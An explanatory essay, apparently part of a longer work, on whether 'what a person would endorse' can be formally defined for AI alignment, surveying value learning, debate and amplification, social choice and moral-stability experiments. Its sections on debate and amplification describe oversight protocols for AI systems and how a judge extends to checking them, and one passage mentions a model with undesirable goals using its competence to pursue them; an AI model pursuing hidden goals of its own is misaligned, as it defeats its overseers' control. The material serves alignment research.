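The commenter seems right that modest assumptions rule out the wildest explanations. But Ana's assistant has to choose between the rational explanation and the forgetful one, and both treat her as fairly sensible. A friend would probably ask what she does when reminded, and trust that over what she does by default. This small assumption brings in something close to endorsement, because it gives priority to the choices she makes when paying attention.

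### Letting some values adjust others

A record of choices also leaves out what people think of their own preferences. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand that they will get only two. Concluding that they prefer two would be a mistake. Similarly, a drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it.

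Armstrong's own proposal uses such higher-order preferences. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* contains an early version, in which an AI estimates how strongly a person holds each value and how strongly each value endorses the others. Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. If these values have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the AI maximises 0.4 times the reward for bacon plus 0.6 times the reward for slimness. Suppose the person also believes, with a weight of 0.5, that short-term pleasures matter less, and this belief endorses the taste for bacon at −0.4. The weight on bacon then falls by 0.5 × 0.4, to 0.2.

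Values can refer to one another in a circle, so Armstrong takes them in every possible order, lets each value affect only those that come after it, and averages the results. The belief about pleasures comes before the taste for bacon in half the orders, so the final weight on bacon is 0.3. Disapproval can reduce a value's weight to zero but not below it, because someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" is not asking the AI to make them fat.

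People have no settled view on some questions. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone would come to oppose liposuction after reading a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by", but not after one that begins "efficient people can optimise by". The AI therefore averages the weights the person would give across possible futures. It counts only futures in which the person has considered the matter and developed values naturally, without undue influence from the AI. Armstrong says that defining these futures exactly is vitally important and that he has not fully worked out how.

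In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong builds a person's utility function from what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons she makes within her own mental picture of a situation, leaving everything else aside. Her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences and how to combine them, also help determine the function.

The early version uses endorsement in two places, when some values adjust the weight of others and when the AI consults later, more considered views. The result depends mostly on which futures count as natural. The AI also needs normative assumptions before it can estimate anything, for example that feeling ashamed after eating bacon is a sign of valuing slimness. Armstrong considers a person who would reject any account of their values because a machine had computed it. If the person would object equally to every answer, he thinks it may be reasonable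 to ignore the objection. That may be sensible for an AI that has to act, but the person would not endorse the resulting values.

### Reading values from the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann treat explanations as equally good if they predict the same behaviour. The brain offers further evidence, because two brains could produce the same behaviour in different ways. Sotala suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the brain may record them partly as positive or negative feelings. Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, so people can want things without liking them, as happens with compulsions. Sotala prioritises liking, a normative assumption that he presents as a preliminary conjecture. Endorsement has no separate role in his definition.

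June Ku's proposal, MetaEthical AI, does give endorsement a central role. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including everyone's brain. Ku first looks for a decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in a person's brain. The algorithm should also compress her behaviour well and provide a charitable interpretation of her, which roughly means one that makes good sense of her beliefs and choices. In Ku's model, her simplest thoughts refer to her own sensations, and more complicated thoughts combine the simple ones. The thought of a gym, for example, might amount to "whatever causes these sights and sounds".

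The algorithm includes the standards by which Ana decides what to value and how to decide. These standards, which Ku calls higher-order, determine the result. The definition asks what utility function Ana would arrive at if she followed her own standards better and her values did not change for unrelated reasons. Suppose one of her standards is that guilt should not determine how she spends her money. If applying it leads her to stop valuing the gym, the definition includes that change, but it excludes changes caused by noise, bias or mere association. Ku suspects that people's standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, but leaves that for the AI to find out.

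A critic asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. That answer is clear only if the person's brain contains fairly definite standards. Ku originally hoped to extract these standards directly, but decided that brains are too messy. The definition now simulates many ways Ana's brain might continue, favours those that keep her recognisably the same agent, and combines the results.

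Ku contrasts the proposal with Christiano's 2012 definition, which simulates a whole person with all her biases. Ku's definition also simulates her brain, which narrows the contrast. The remaining difference depends on whether the test for distortions works.

Much also depends on charity, which helps rule out the anti-rational explanation but could make Ana's forgetfulness look like a considered wish to keep the gym. Another critic pointed out that a being able to predict every particle in a person's brain could predict what she does without attributing beliefs or desires to her. Anyone who claims that one interpretation is better must therefore specify by whose standards. The critic suggested using the person's own standards, but finding them already requires some interpretation of her brain.

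### Looking for what a person is unusually good at achieving

Vanessa Kosoy proposes a different test. On her measure, behaviour is goal-directed if a short description of a goal accounts for success that only a much longer program could match. In a simplified form, the measure for a person's complete pattern of behaviour, π, is

g(π) = the largest value, over all utility functions U, of K(π′) − K(U)

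K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, and π′ is the simplest pattern of behaviour that does at least as well as π according to U. Suppose the shortest program that describes the goal of winning at chess is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest program that plays at least as well as a certain grandmaster is 50,000 bits long. Attributing this goal to the grandmaster then scores 50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000.

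This would exclude all three of the strange explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct. Kosoy notes that a utility function that rewards whatever the person does takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so its score is close to zero. If every outcome has the same value, the simplest possible behaviour does as well as any other, so there is no skill to explain. If the utility function is the reverse of what the person pursues, she does so badly by it that almost any simple behaviour would do at least as well. The approach depends mainly on the assumption that people's values are the things they are unusually good at achieving.

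That assumption could pick out the wrong goals. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar rule, which selects simple rewards that a person pursues effectively, and then noted that it tends to select simple goals that are only means to other ends. For example, much of what Ana does skilfully brings in money, and "have more money" is a short description. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, apart from local choices of zero and unit. She later accepted that the conjecture is false as stated, because if the agent never takes some action, changing the values of everything that would follow from it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Other versions may still be true.

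Kosoy calls her proposed use of this measure physicalist superimitation. The AI would work out what a person is trying to achieve and then pursue the same goals much more effectively. To find the person, it would use a theory of which computations the universe is running and apply the measure of goal-directedness to identify which are agents. It would then look for the agent with which it exchanges the most immediate influence, such as the user in the room where it starts up. It would imitate only the user as she was before it began to influence her, which protects her just as judging by Bob's original preferences protected him.

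The plan is still informal, and Kosoy identifies a central difficulty. The AI could presumably infer a utility function perfectly only from a perfect agent, and it could not improve on that agent's performance. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred values might cancel the benefit of pursuing those values more effectively. Kosoy hopes that the AI's greater computing power will still produce a net gain.

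Kosoy's proposal has no separate step for endorsement, which is supposed to follow from the definition. She would like to prove that the AI maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. A user who knew this and had such a utility function would choose to run that AI. Kosoy responds to the objection that people don't have utility functions by arguing that asking whether an AI is "good" or "safe" already treats people as having more or less definite values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This defence of the approximation is reasonable for many purposes, but weaker for a strong optimiser, which tends to find the cases where a definition fails.

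### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour can show only some of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either. He infers this from values that almost everyone has, such as staying healthy. He concludes that the links between means and ends, which he calls a rational structure, make values predictable even in situations that have never occurred.

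His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome *o* is its value for its own sake, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other things she values:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Impact compares the expected value of each further outcome *x*ᵢ with and without *o*, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose the flu has a value of −10 for Miriam and staying well has a value of 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. The expected values are then −2 and −0.5, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

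An ordinary utility function can record that Miriam values both the vaccine and staying well, but not that she values the vaccine because it helps her stay well. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning might therefore infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An assistant that made this mistake might keep booking her injections after a new strain had made them useless. Sotala gives a legal example of the same problem. American law once held that landowners owned the space above their land without limit. When aeroplanes made that unworkable, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. A system that had recorded only people's preference for unlimited ownership, and not their reasons for it, would have had no basis for predicting this change.

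The method needs some values to start from, and it needs to separate values from beliefs. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that he hates anchovies would make the second explanation more likely, but someone would first have to establish that he hates them. The method depends most on the assumption that people's values fit together as means and ends. This seems safe in the scorpion example but less safe when Ana goes to the gym, which might be a means to health or a way of avoiding guilt.

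De Font-Reaulx leaves open a question that involves endorsement. Should an AI help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health? His formula can give either answer, depending on whose probabilities go into it. Suppose smoking gives a pleasure worth 3 and serious illness has a value of −100. If the smoker believes that smoking raises the risk of illness by one percentage point, smoking is worth 2 to them. If it really raises the risk by 20 points, using the accurate figure makes it worth −17. Correcting the beliefs comes close to asking what the smoker would want if better informed, as Railton's advisor does. But it does not change *r*(*o*), so it would not show whether the smoker would come to care less about the pleasure itself after further reflection.

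## Whether the definitions agree with one another

Very different definitions of calculation turned out to cover the same cases, which was evidence for each of them. Some definitions of a person's values rely on her judgment after reflection, and others infer her values from her behavior. Agreement between these would support both in the same way, but a small example shows that they can disagree.

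Suppose Ana's gym offers her a year's membership at a discount, and her assistant has to accept or decline before it can contact her. On reflection, she would value a year of paying and going at 10, a year of paying and not going at −4, and a year without the gym at 0. She would give herself a 40% chance of going. The assistant has three years of her records and estimates the chance at 10%. Ana has let nine out of ten unused subscriptions renew. Under the noisy-choice formula, with β at 1, odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of about 2.2 in favour of renewing.

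| What decides | Accept | Decline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating of the act, after reflection | 1.6 | 0 | Accept |
| Ana's values for the outcomes, with the assistant's probabilities | −2.6 | 0 | Decline |
| Reward inferred from her past choices | 2.2 | 0 | Accept |

Her rating and her record agree here only by coincidence. If she gave herself a 20% chance of going, her rating of accepting would fall to −1.2, and the other two rows would stay the same. Each row depends on a number that doesn't affect the others, so any combination of results is possible.

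The definitions do agree about someone who is well informed and mostly does what she wants, and whose judgement therefore hardly needs idealising. If Ana had seen the records and believed them, she would use the assistant's probabilities, and her rating of the act would match the value of the outcome (as long as the outcome includes how the assistant made the decision). Her past choices would also fit that rating if her values were stable and her mistakes were random. This agreement is weak evidence for any of the definitions, just as ordinary arithmetic was a weak test of the primitive recursive functions.

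The equivalence proofs of the 1930s also showed mathematicians how to translate a function's definition from one system into another. Nobody has a comparable method for deriving Ana's reflective verdict from a record of her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any such method would need assumptions that can't be drawn from the record. Many definitions are also too vague to compare. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that some didn't define value alignment, and that the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow.

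### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Methods that learn from behaviour can interpret ten kinds of feedback with the same noisy-choice formula, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The feedback includes comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions, physically pushing a robot, and switching it off. The state of a room can also count, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that someone wanted them that way.

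To use the formula, a designer has to specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be only implicit, and a "grounding", which translates each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and doing nothing. The grounding translates switching it off into what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, and doing nothing into what the robot was about to do.

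Suppose a robot is heading for a vase and considers two reward functions equally likely. Stopping is better by 2 under the first, and carrying on is better by 1 under the second. With β at 1, a person would switch the robot off 88% of the time if the first were correct and 27% of the time if the second were. If she switches it off, the odds shift by about 3.3 to 1 towards the first. If she does nothing, they shift by about 6 to 1 towards the second. But if she was out of the room, she couldn't have switched it off, so her inaction isn't evidence for either reward function, and the robot would have drawn a strong conclusion from a mistake about her options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk when options are implicit.

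This result is useful for combining evidence, but it is much weaker than a proof of equivalence. The ten kinds of feedback share a form but give different information. In the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does. Some older methods also needed slight changes to fit. Because a designer can choose both the options and the grounding, a great deal of behaviour could be made to fit, so a method's fit is little evidence that it finds the right values. All ten also assume that people roughly maximise a reward function. If that assumption is wrong, their agreement is the systematic error that Kreisel worried about.

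### How far debate and amplification extend a judge

Some proposals for overseeing AI extend a person's judgement to questions she couldn't answer alone. Researchers compare them using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

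*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In its example about where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not every consideration about every destination. If both sides play well, the line they choose is evidence about all the others.

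To analyse the idea, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers the question *q* alone, it can solve problems in P. If an AI system finds a supporting argument *x* for H to check, they can solve problems in NP. With a reply from an opponent, Alice wins if

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*)

This means there is an argument *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H decides in her favour. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE.

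Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. She must also state how many there are in each half of the range, and at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues describe these complexity results only as analogies, since nobody expects practical training to achieve perfect play on all such problems.

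Amplification trains an AI system to imitate a person who can consult the system itself. In the ideal case it produces HCH, in which a person consults copies of herself who can do the same. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that this also reaches PSPACE. For a while, then, debate and amplification appeared to match. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that amplification reaches a class at least as large, and gave this comparison:

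| Class | Problems it contains | Methods shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification with short messages (by imitation or by approval); recursive reward modelling; market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
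| R | Decidable by any Turing machine | Amplification with pointers; market making with pointers |

In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the next AI system. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In cross-examination, one debater questions the other about separate parts of an argument, and the debater being questioned can't see its earlier answers.

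The two proofs about amplification differ in what the copies pass to one another. In the first, each copy receives the entire memory of a Turing machine, carries out one step and passes on the result, so the memory has to be short enough to read. In the second, a copy receives a small question, such as which symbol the machine is reading after step *i*, and answers it by asking other copies about the machine after step *i* − 1. The question stays short even when the step number is enormous, because 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 binary digits to write. With pointers, the copies can also refer to texts too long for any of them to read, and the process can then decide anything a Turing machine can.

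Hubinger's classes are lower bounds, so methods in different rows could turn out to be equally powerful. But debate with a polynomial-time judge solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, and R is provably larger, so debate and amplification with pointers differ in power. Changing the format of the messages changes what the process can decide, whereas a Turing machine computes the same functions however many squares it can see at once.

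Commenters on Hubinger's first post disagreed about how literally to take the model. One argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody could build the perfect players that the safety arguments rely on. Another replied that P is only an analogy for what people can judge, since a person can solve some small instances of problems thought to be outside P but can't multiply a trillion numbers. He thought it still helped to know what a method would do if training were perfect. This seems a sound defence of the research, but it means the classes describe idealised procedures and not anything people have done.

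### Judgement as a black box

Later theorems give the human judge a larger role. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. Some of the most famous results about checking a powerful computer's work require the problem to have an exact mathematical definition, so they are false once the computation can consult a black box. Making two systems compete restores much of the lost ability to check the work.

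The motivating example is a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Under suitable assumptions, a debate can provably check a long computation that relies on human judgement with a fixed number of questions to a person, however long the computation is. The honest side also needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

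*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the location Bob gives, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, this takes 23 bits, 20 for the location and three for the values.

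Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Alice might divide a false claim into 100 smaller ones, with neither side able to tell which is false. If Bob has to pick one to challenge, he has a 1% chance of finding it. In the paper's protocol, he instead gives a probability for each claim, and Alice has to identify one he estimated badly. If Bob gives each claim 99% and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so Alice's argument fails. Some correct arguments also fail for this reason. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change when these probabilities change slightly.

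These theorems take the human oracle's judgement as given and show how far a procedure can extend it. The proofs would work equally well if Ana's brother answered instead of Ana, or if Ana answered after a minute's thought instead of a year's. Agreement between debate and amplification would therefore show that they extend the same judgement equally far. That would be valuable to anyone who trusts the judgement, but it would be no evidence that Ana would endorse it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a company might argue that a system trained this way is safe, restricts the system to research questions and excludes those that involve value judgements.

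Value judgements can also break the symmetry that the proofs rely on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that changing who speaks first in a mathematical debate changes the number of bits the judge reads by at most one. It can't change the right answer. But when Ana considered letting her assistant manage her subscriptions, the argument she heard first counted for more. If one debater argues for the plan and the other against it, whoever speaks first wins, so the speaking order would determine what she endorses.

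### A possible counterpart of the universal machine

Turing described a single machine that could carry out the steps of any other machine, given a description of it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano looks for a similar property in teams of people. He asks whether a large enough team, organised as in HCH or debate, could understand anything that any computation understands, or whether some effective kinds of reasoning would always be beyond it.

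Christiano's definition compares a question-answering system A with an arbitrary computation C. A's beliefs are the answers it gives. C may not answer questions at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, if a chess program chooses a move, an observer might infer that it "believes" the alternative loses. A has to be better informed than C under all these interpretations.

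He defines "better informed" from the standpoint of an observer whose expectations are 𝔼. If 𝔼¹ stands for the beliefs of A and 𝔼² for those of C, then A dominates C when

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Roughly, whatever the observer learns about what A and C believe, she still goes with A. Suppose A gives a bridge a 70% chance of surviving a flood and C gives it 20%. An observer who trusts A in this sense, and knows both figures, also gives it 70%.

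No fixed system could dominate every computation, so Christiano lets A grow with C and writes it as A[C]. He calls the family "ascription universal" if A[C] dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] would need only slightly more resources than C, as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown. If C produced a computer design with a hidden flaw that an attacker could exploit, A[C] would detect the flaw.

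If HCH and debate were both universal, each could dominate the other when given a somewhat larger budget. This would be the closest parallel so far to the equivalence of universal machines. But Christiano has not proved that either is universal. He thinks the safety of amplification largely depends on universality, and doubts that either process would be universal if people had to handle arbitrarily complicated inputs. He would restrict people to inputs they can handle sensibly, and hopes these can still express any kind of reasoning.

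The definition has gaps too. Christiano calls the choice of "reasonable" interpretations its biggest source of informality. A commenter objected that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same problem as inferring preferences from them. Another asked about a case where only the observer knows some random number. In that case, no system could dominate anything from her standpoint without also knowing the number. Christiano accepts this consequence and hopes to replace the definition with one based on justified belief.

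Even a proof of universality would mostly concern knowledge. It might show that if any computation could predict whether Ana will use the gym, HCH would give Ana that prediction. Whether she should care more about her health or her freedom to be lazy is a different kind of question, and a system can be better informed about it only if it has a factual answer.

### Randomness, where some definitions agree and others do not

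In algorithmic randomness, the mathematical study of what makes an individual sequence random, the agreement between definitions is more complicated than it is for calculation. There are at least three ways to explain why the sequence 010101… is not random. It fails a statistical test, since a 0 is always followed by a 1. A short program can print any number of its digits. And a gambler who notices the pattern can turn £1 into more than a million pounds in 20 bets by staking everything on each digit at even odds.

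Each explanation leads to a definition of randomness for infinite sequences. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. A second definition requires that no program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence can print that stretch. A third requires that no betting strategy of a suitable kind can win unlimited amounts by betting on the sequence. With the details chosen carefully, the three definitions cover exactly the same sequences.

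However, this agreement depends on how the gambler's capital is computed. In the betting definition that matches Martin-Löf's, a computer can approximate the capital from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. It seems at least as natural to require that the gambler can compute her capital exactly. This allows fewer strategies, so more sequences count as random and the definition is strictly weaker. Claus-Peter Schnorr, who did much of the work on these comparisons, argued that Martin-Löf's tests were not computable enough and proposed an even weaker definition.

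An earlier definition, proposed by Richard von Mises, failed more plainly. It required that in a random sequence of coin tosses, heads come up half the time in the long run, even among tosses picked out by a rule that doesn't look ahead. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that for any countable collection of such rules, some sequence meets this requirement for every rule, yet its running proportion of heads never falls below half. A fair coin would almost certainly not behave like this, so the definition was too broad.

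The agreement among three definitions of randomness therefore identified an important class of sequences, but didn't show that it was the only reasonable one. Mathematicians can at least prove which definitions are stronger and describe sequences on which they differ. Endorsement might eventually have a few precise definitions like these, suited to different purposes. At present, the definitions of endorsement agree less than those of randomness do, and critics have no theorem like Ville's to identify the faulty ones.

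### Combining many people's approval

A definition of what Ana would endorse does not determine what people in general would endorse. Suppose Ana, her brother and their mother are deciding whether to split the cost of the family film account, let Ana pay for everyone, or cancel it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Split | Cancel | Ana pays |
| Brother | Ana pays | Split | Cancel |
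| Mother | Cancel | Ana pays | Split |

Two of the three prefer splitting to cancelling, two prefer cancelling to Ana paying, and two prefer Ana paying to splitting. An assistant that held votes on two options at a time could get any result by choosing the order of the votes. The same thing happened with Ana's two arguments, except that here each person's preferences are consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and no single person's ranking always decides the result. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem, and a related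 one by Amartya Sen about unanimity and personal liberty, to groups of people whose feedback trains an AI system.

Developers who collect feedback from many people are already using a rule to combine their judgments, even if they never chose one. The usual method trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs and gives each output a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people judge by different standards that the data doesn't record, this method ranks options by a Borda count, which scores each option by how often people prefer it to each of the others.

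In an invented example, 60 of 100 users want their assistant to cancel unused subscriptions automatically. Their second choice is a list of cancellations to approve, and their last is a yearly reminder. The other 40 prefer the list, then the reminder, then automatic cancellation. If each user compares every pair, automatic cancellation wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, for a total score of 1.2. The list wins 40% against automatic cancellation and 100% against the reminder, for a total of 1.4, so the model learns to prefer the list. Without the reminder, which no user ranks first, automatic cancellation would have won by 60 to 40.

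Either outcome is defensible, because most users prefer automatic cancellation but nobody ranks the list last. The formula that fits each user's choices does not determine which of these facts should matter more, and a developer who relies on the standard method makes that choice without considering it.

### When the conflict is within one person's judgements

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may be less of an obstacle for AI systems than for elections, because it relies on constraints that AI systems may not face, such as having no way to compare how strongly different people feel. He is more worried by theorems about which populations are better than others, because they involve conflicts between principles that a single person may hold.

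A rough version of one of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a thousand people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 90.

1. Raise them to 91 and add a great many people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody is worse off and the new lives are good, so the result is no worse.
2. Put everyone at level 2. If there are enough people at the bottom, this more equal result is at least as good.
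3. Raise everyone to level 3, which is better still.

A vast population at level 3 is therefore better than the original thousand. But many people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the original thousand is such a population, the judgements form a cycle, and no utility function can satisfy them all.

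Eckersley argues that learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because the same conflict will appear in their answers when a system asks them to compare pairs. Ana might sincerely endorse each step and also the final belief that contradicts them. An ideal adviser could tell her to give one up, but the theorem doesn't indicate which, and different reflective people defend different choices.

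Eckersley would let the system treat some pairs as incomparable. He proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in such a circle open, because the others would settle a single open one. For example, if A is no better than B and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C. The system also needs a policy for the open comparisons, such as asking a person, doing nothing or looking for a clearly better option. Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

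### Whether ideal reasoners would converge

Combining people's values would be much easier if reflection made those values converge. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much thinking about AI alignment assumes that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would come to agree on a single ethics. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They reject this axiom and explore what follows, much as mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines to get a different but consistent geometry.

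Their examples include fairness, which can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. They cite evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from some of the same group, describes societies as working despite misalignment "that cannot be argued away". Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live together without sharing objectives.

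This is good evidence against expecting actual people to converge soon. It is weaker evidence about ideal reasoners, because nobody has observed people with unlimited time and no biases. Supporters of convergence lack these observations too, and they are making the stronger claim. If a definition of what humanity would endorse gives an answer only when everyone converges, it may never give one.

If people did not converge on the same conclusions, that alone would not undermine a definition of what Ana would endorse. She and her brother could each reach a definite conclusion, even if the two conclusions differed. Their disagreement becomes a problem when a system needs one answer for both.

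Agreement might also be possible in principle but take too long to reach. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) models idealised agents who exchange messages until their expectations about a set of tasks are close enough. Even with unlimited computing power, they can't always do this efficiently when there are many agents or many tasks. With limited computing power, his best current guarantee for agents that have to imitate perfect reasoners can, in the worst case, require more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. To avoid this, Nayebi suggests restricting the tasks and starting from shared expectations.

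### Weaker conditions, shared procedures and plural targets

One way to avoid the impossibility theorems is to stop requiring a rule that works for every possible set of preferences. Suppose the family is deciding how much the assistant may spend without asking. Ana wants a limit of £10, her mother £50 and her brother £200, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their own. Then £50 beats either alternative by two votes to one, and the majority preferences cannot form a circle. This works when everyone arranges the options along the same line, but the film account shows how easily a choice can fail to meet that condition.

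Another option is to compare how strongly people feel, as Eckersley's remark about Arrow suggests. If splitting the cost matters enormously to Ana and the others hardly care, that seems relevant. But then someone has to decide how one person's scale compares with another's. The same problem arose when the assistant combined candidate utility functions for Ana alone.

People could instead agree on a procedure. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that voting theory should help determine who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, treats alignment as the problem of finding fair principles for including people's different values. An explicit rule has clear advantages over an accidental Borda count because the people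 it affects can examine it and object.

A definition that names a procedure, such as "whatever this vote produces," can also be as exact as anything in the theory of calculation. But Leibo and colleagues point out that people often accept a judge's ruling they dislike because they consider the process valid. Ana's brother might likewise accept a family vote to cancel the film account without endorsing the cancellation. A formal model of the procedure would capture what people accept as legitimate, which may be a better target than endorsement for a public institution but a worse one for a personal assistant. People may also disagree about which procedure to use. In the subscriptions example, supporters of automatic cancellation have an obvious reason to prefer majority voting.

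The last reply gives up on a single target. Leibo and colleagues would let communities set different standards for their AI systems and revise them over time, with authority spread across many institutions. This suits systems that can behave differently in different places, but it helps less with a decision that affects everyone, such as whether to build a more powerful system.

Different targets can also conflict within one system. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals that researchers call alignment: that a system does its tasks reliably, that it avoids worsening harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue undesirable goals of its own. Making a model state fewer falsehoods serves the first goal and often the second. But if the model has undesirable goals, greater competence may help it pursue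 them. A developer who adopts all three targets still has to decide between them when they conflict, and the people affected may not agree on how to do so.

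## Experiments on whether people's considered approval is stable

We can combine Ana's judgements with her family's only if hers remain stable for long enough. If she would approve of a plan on Tuesday and reject it on Wednesday, with nothing new to consider, there is no definite fact that would make a formal model's output of "endorsed" correct. Experiments can measure how stable people's ordinary judgements are and what changes them.

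Changed answers do not by themselves rule out a formal model of what people would endorse. People also make mistakes in long multiplication, and nobody counts these against the Church-Turing thesis, because checking the calculation shows which answer was wrong. Moral questions have no such check, so when someone changes her answer, an experimenter has to infer from the pattern of changes whether she was wavering or had learned something.

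### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and analysed the 19 who gave at least half of the requested answers. For another study, with more complicated patients, they recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who met the same threshold.

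In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work ten hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours and is overweight. A received 63% of the choices. On average, participants gave their more frequent answer to this pair 86% of the time. The figures were similar for the other two hard pairs in that study and at least 99% for the easy pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

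Boerstler and colleagues put the instability on controversial pairs at around 10 to 18%. The chance that two answers disagree can be higher. If someone independently picks A with 86% probability each time, she will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time, since she can switch from A to B or from B to A.

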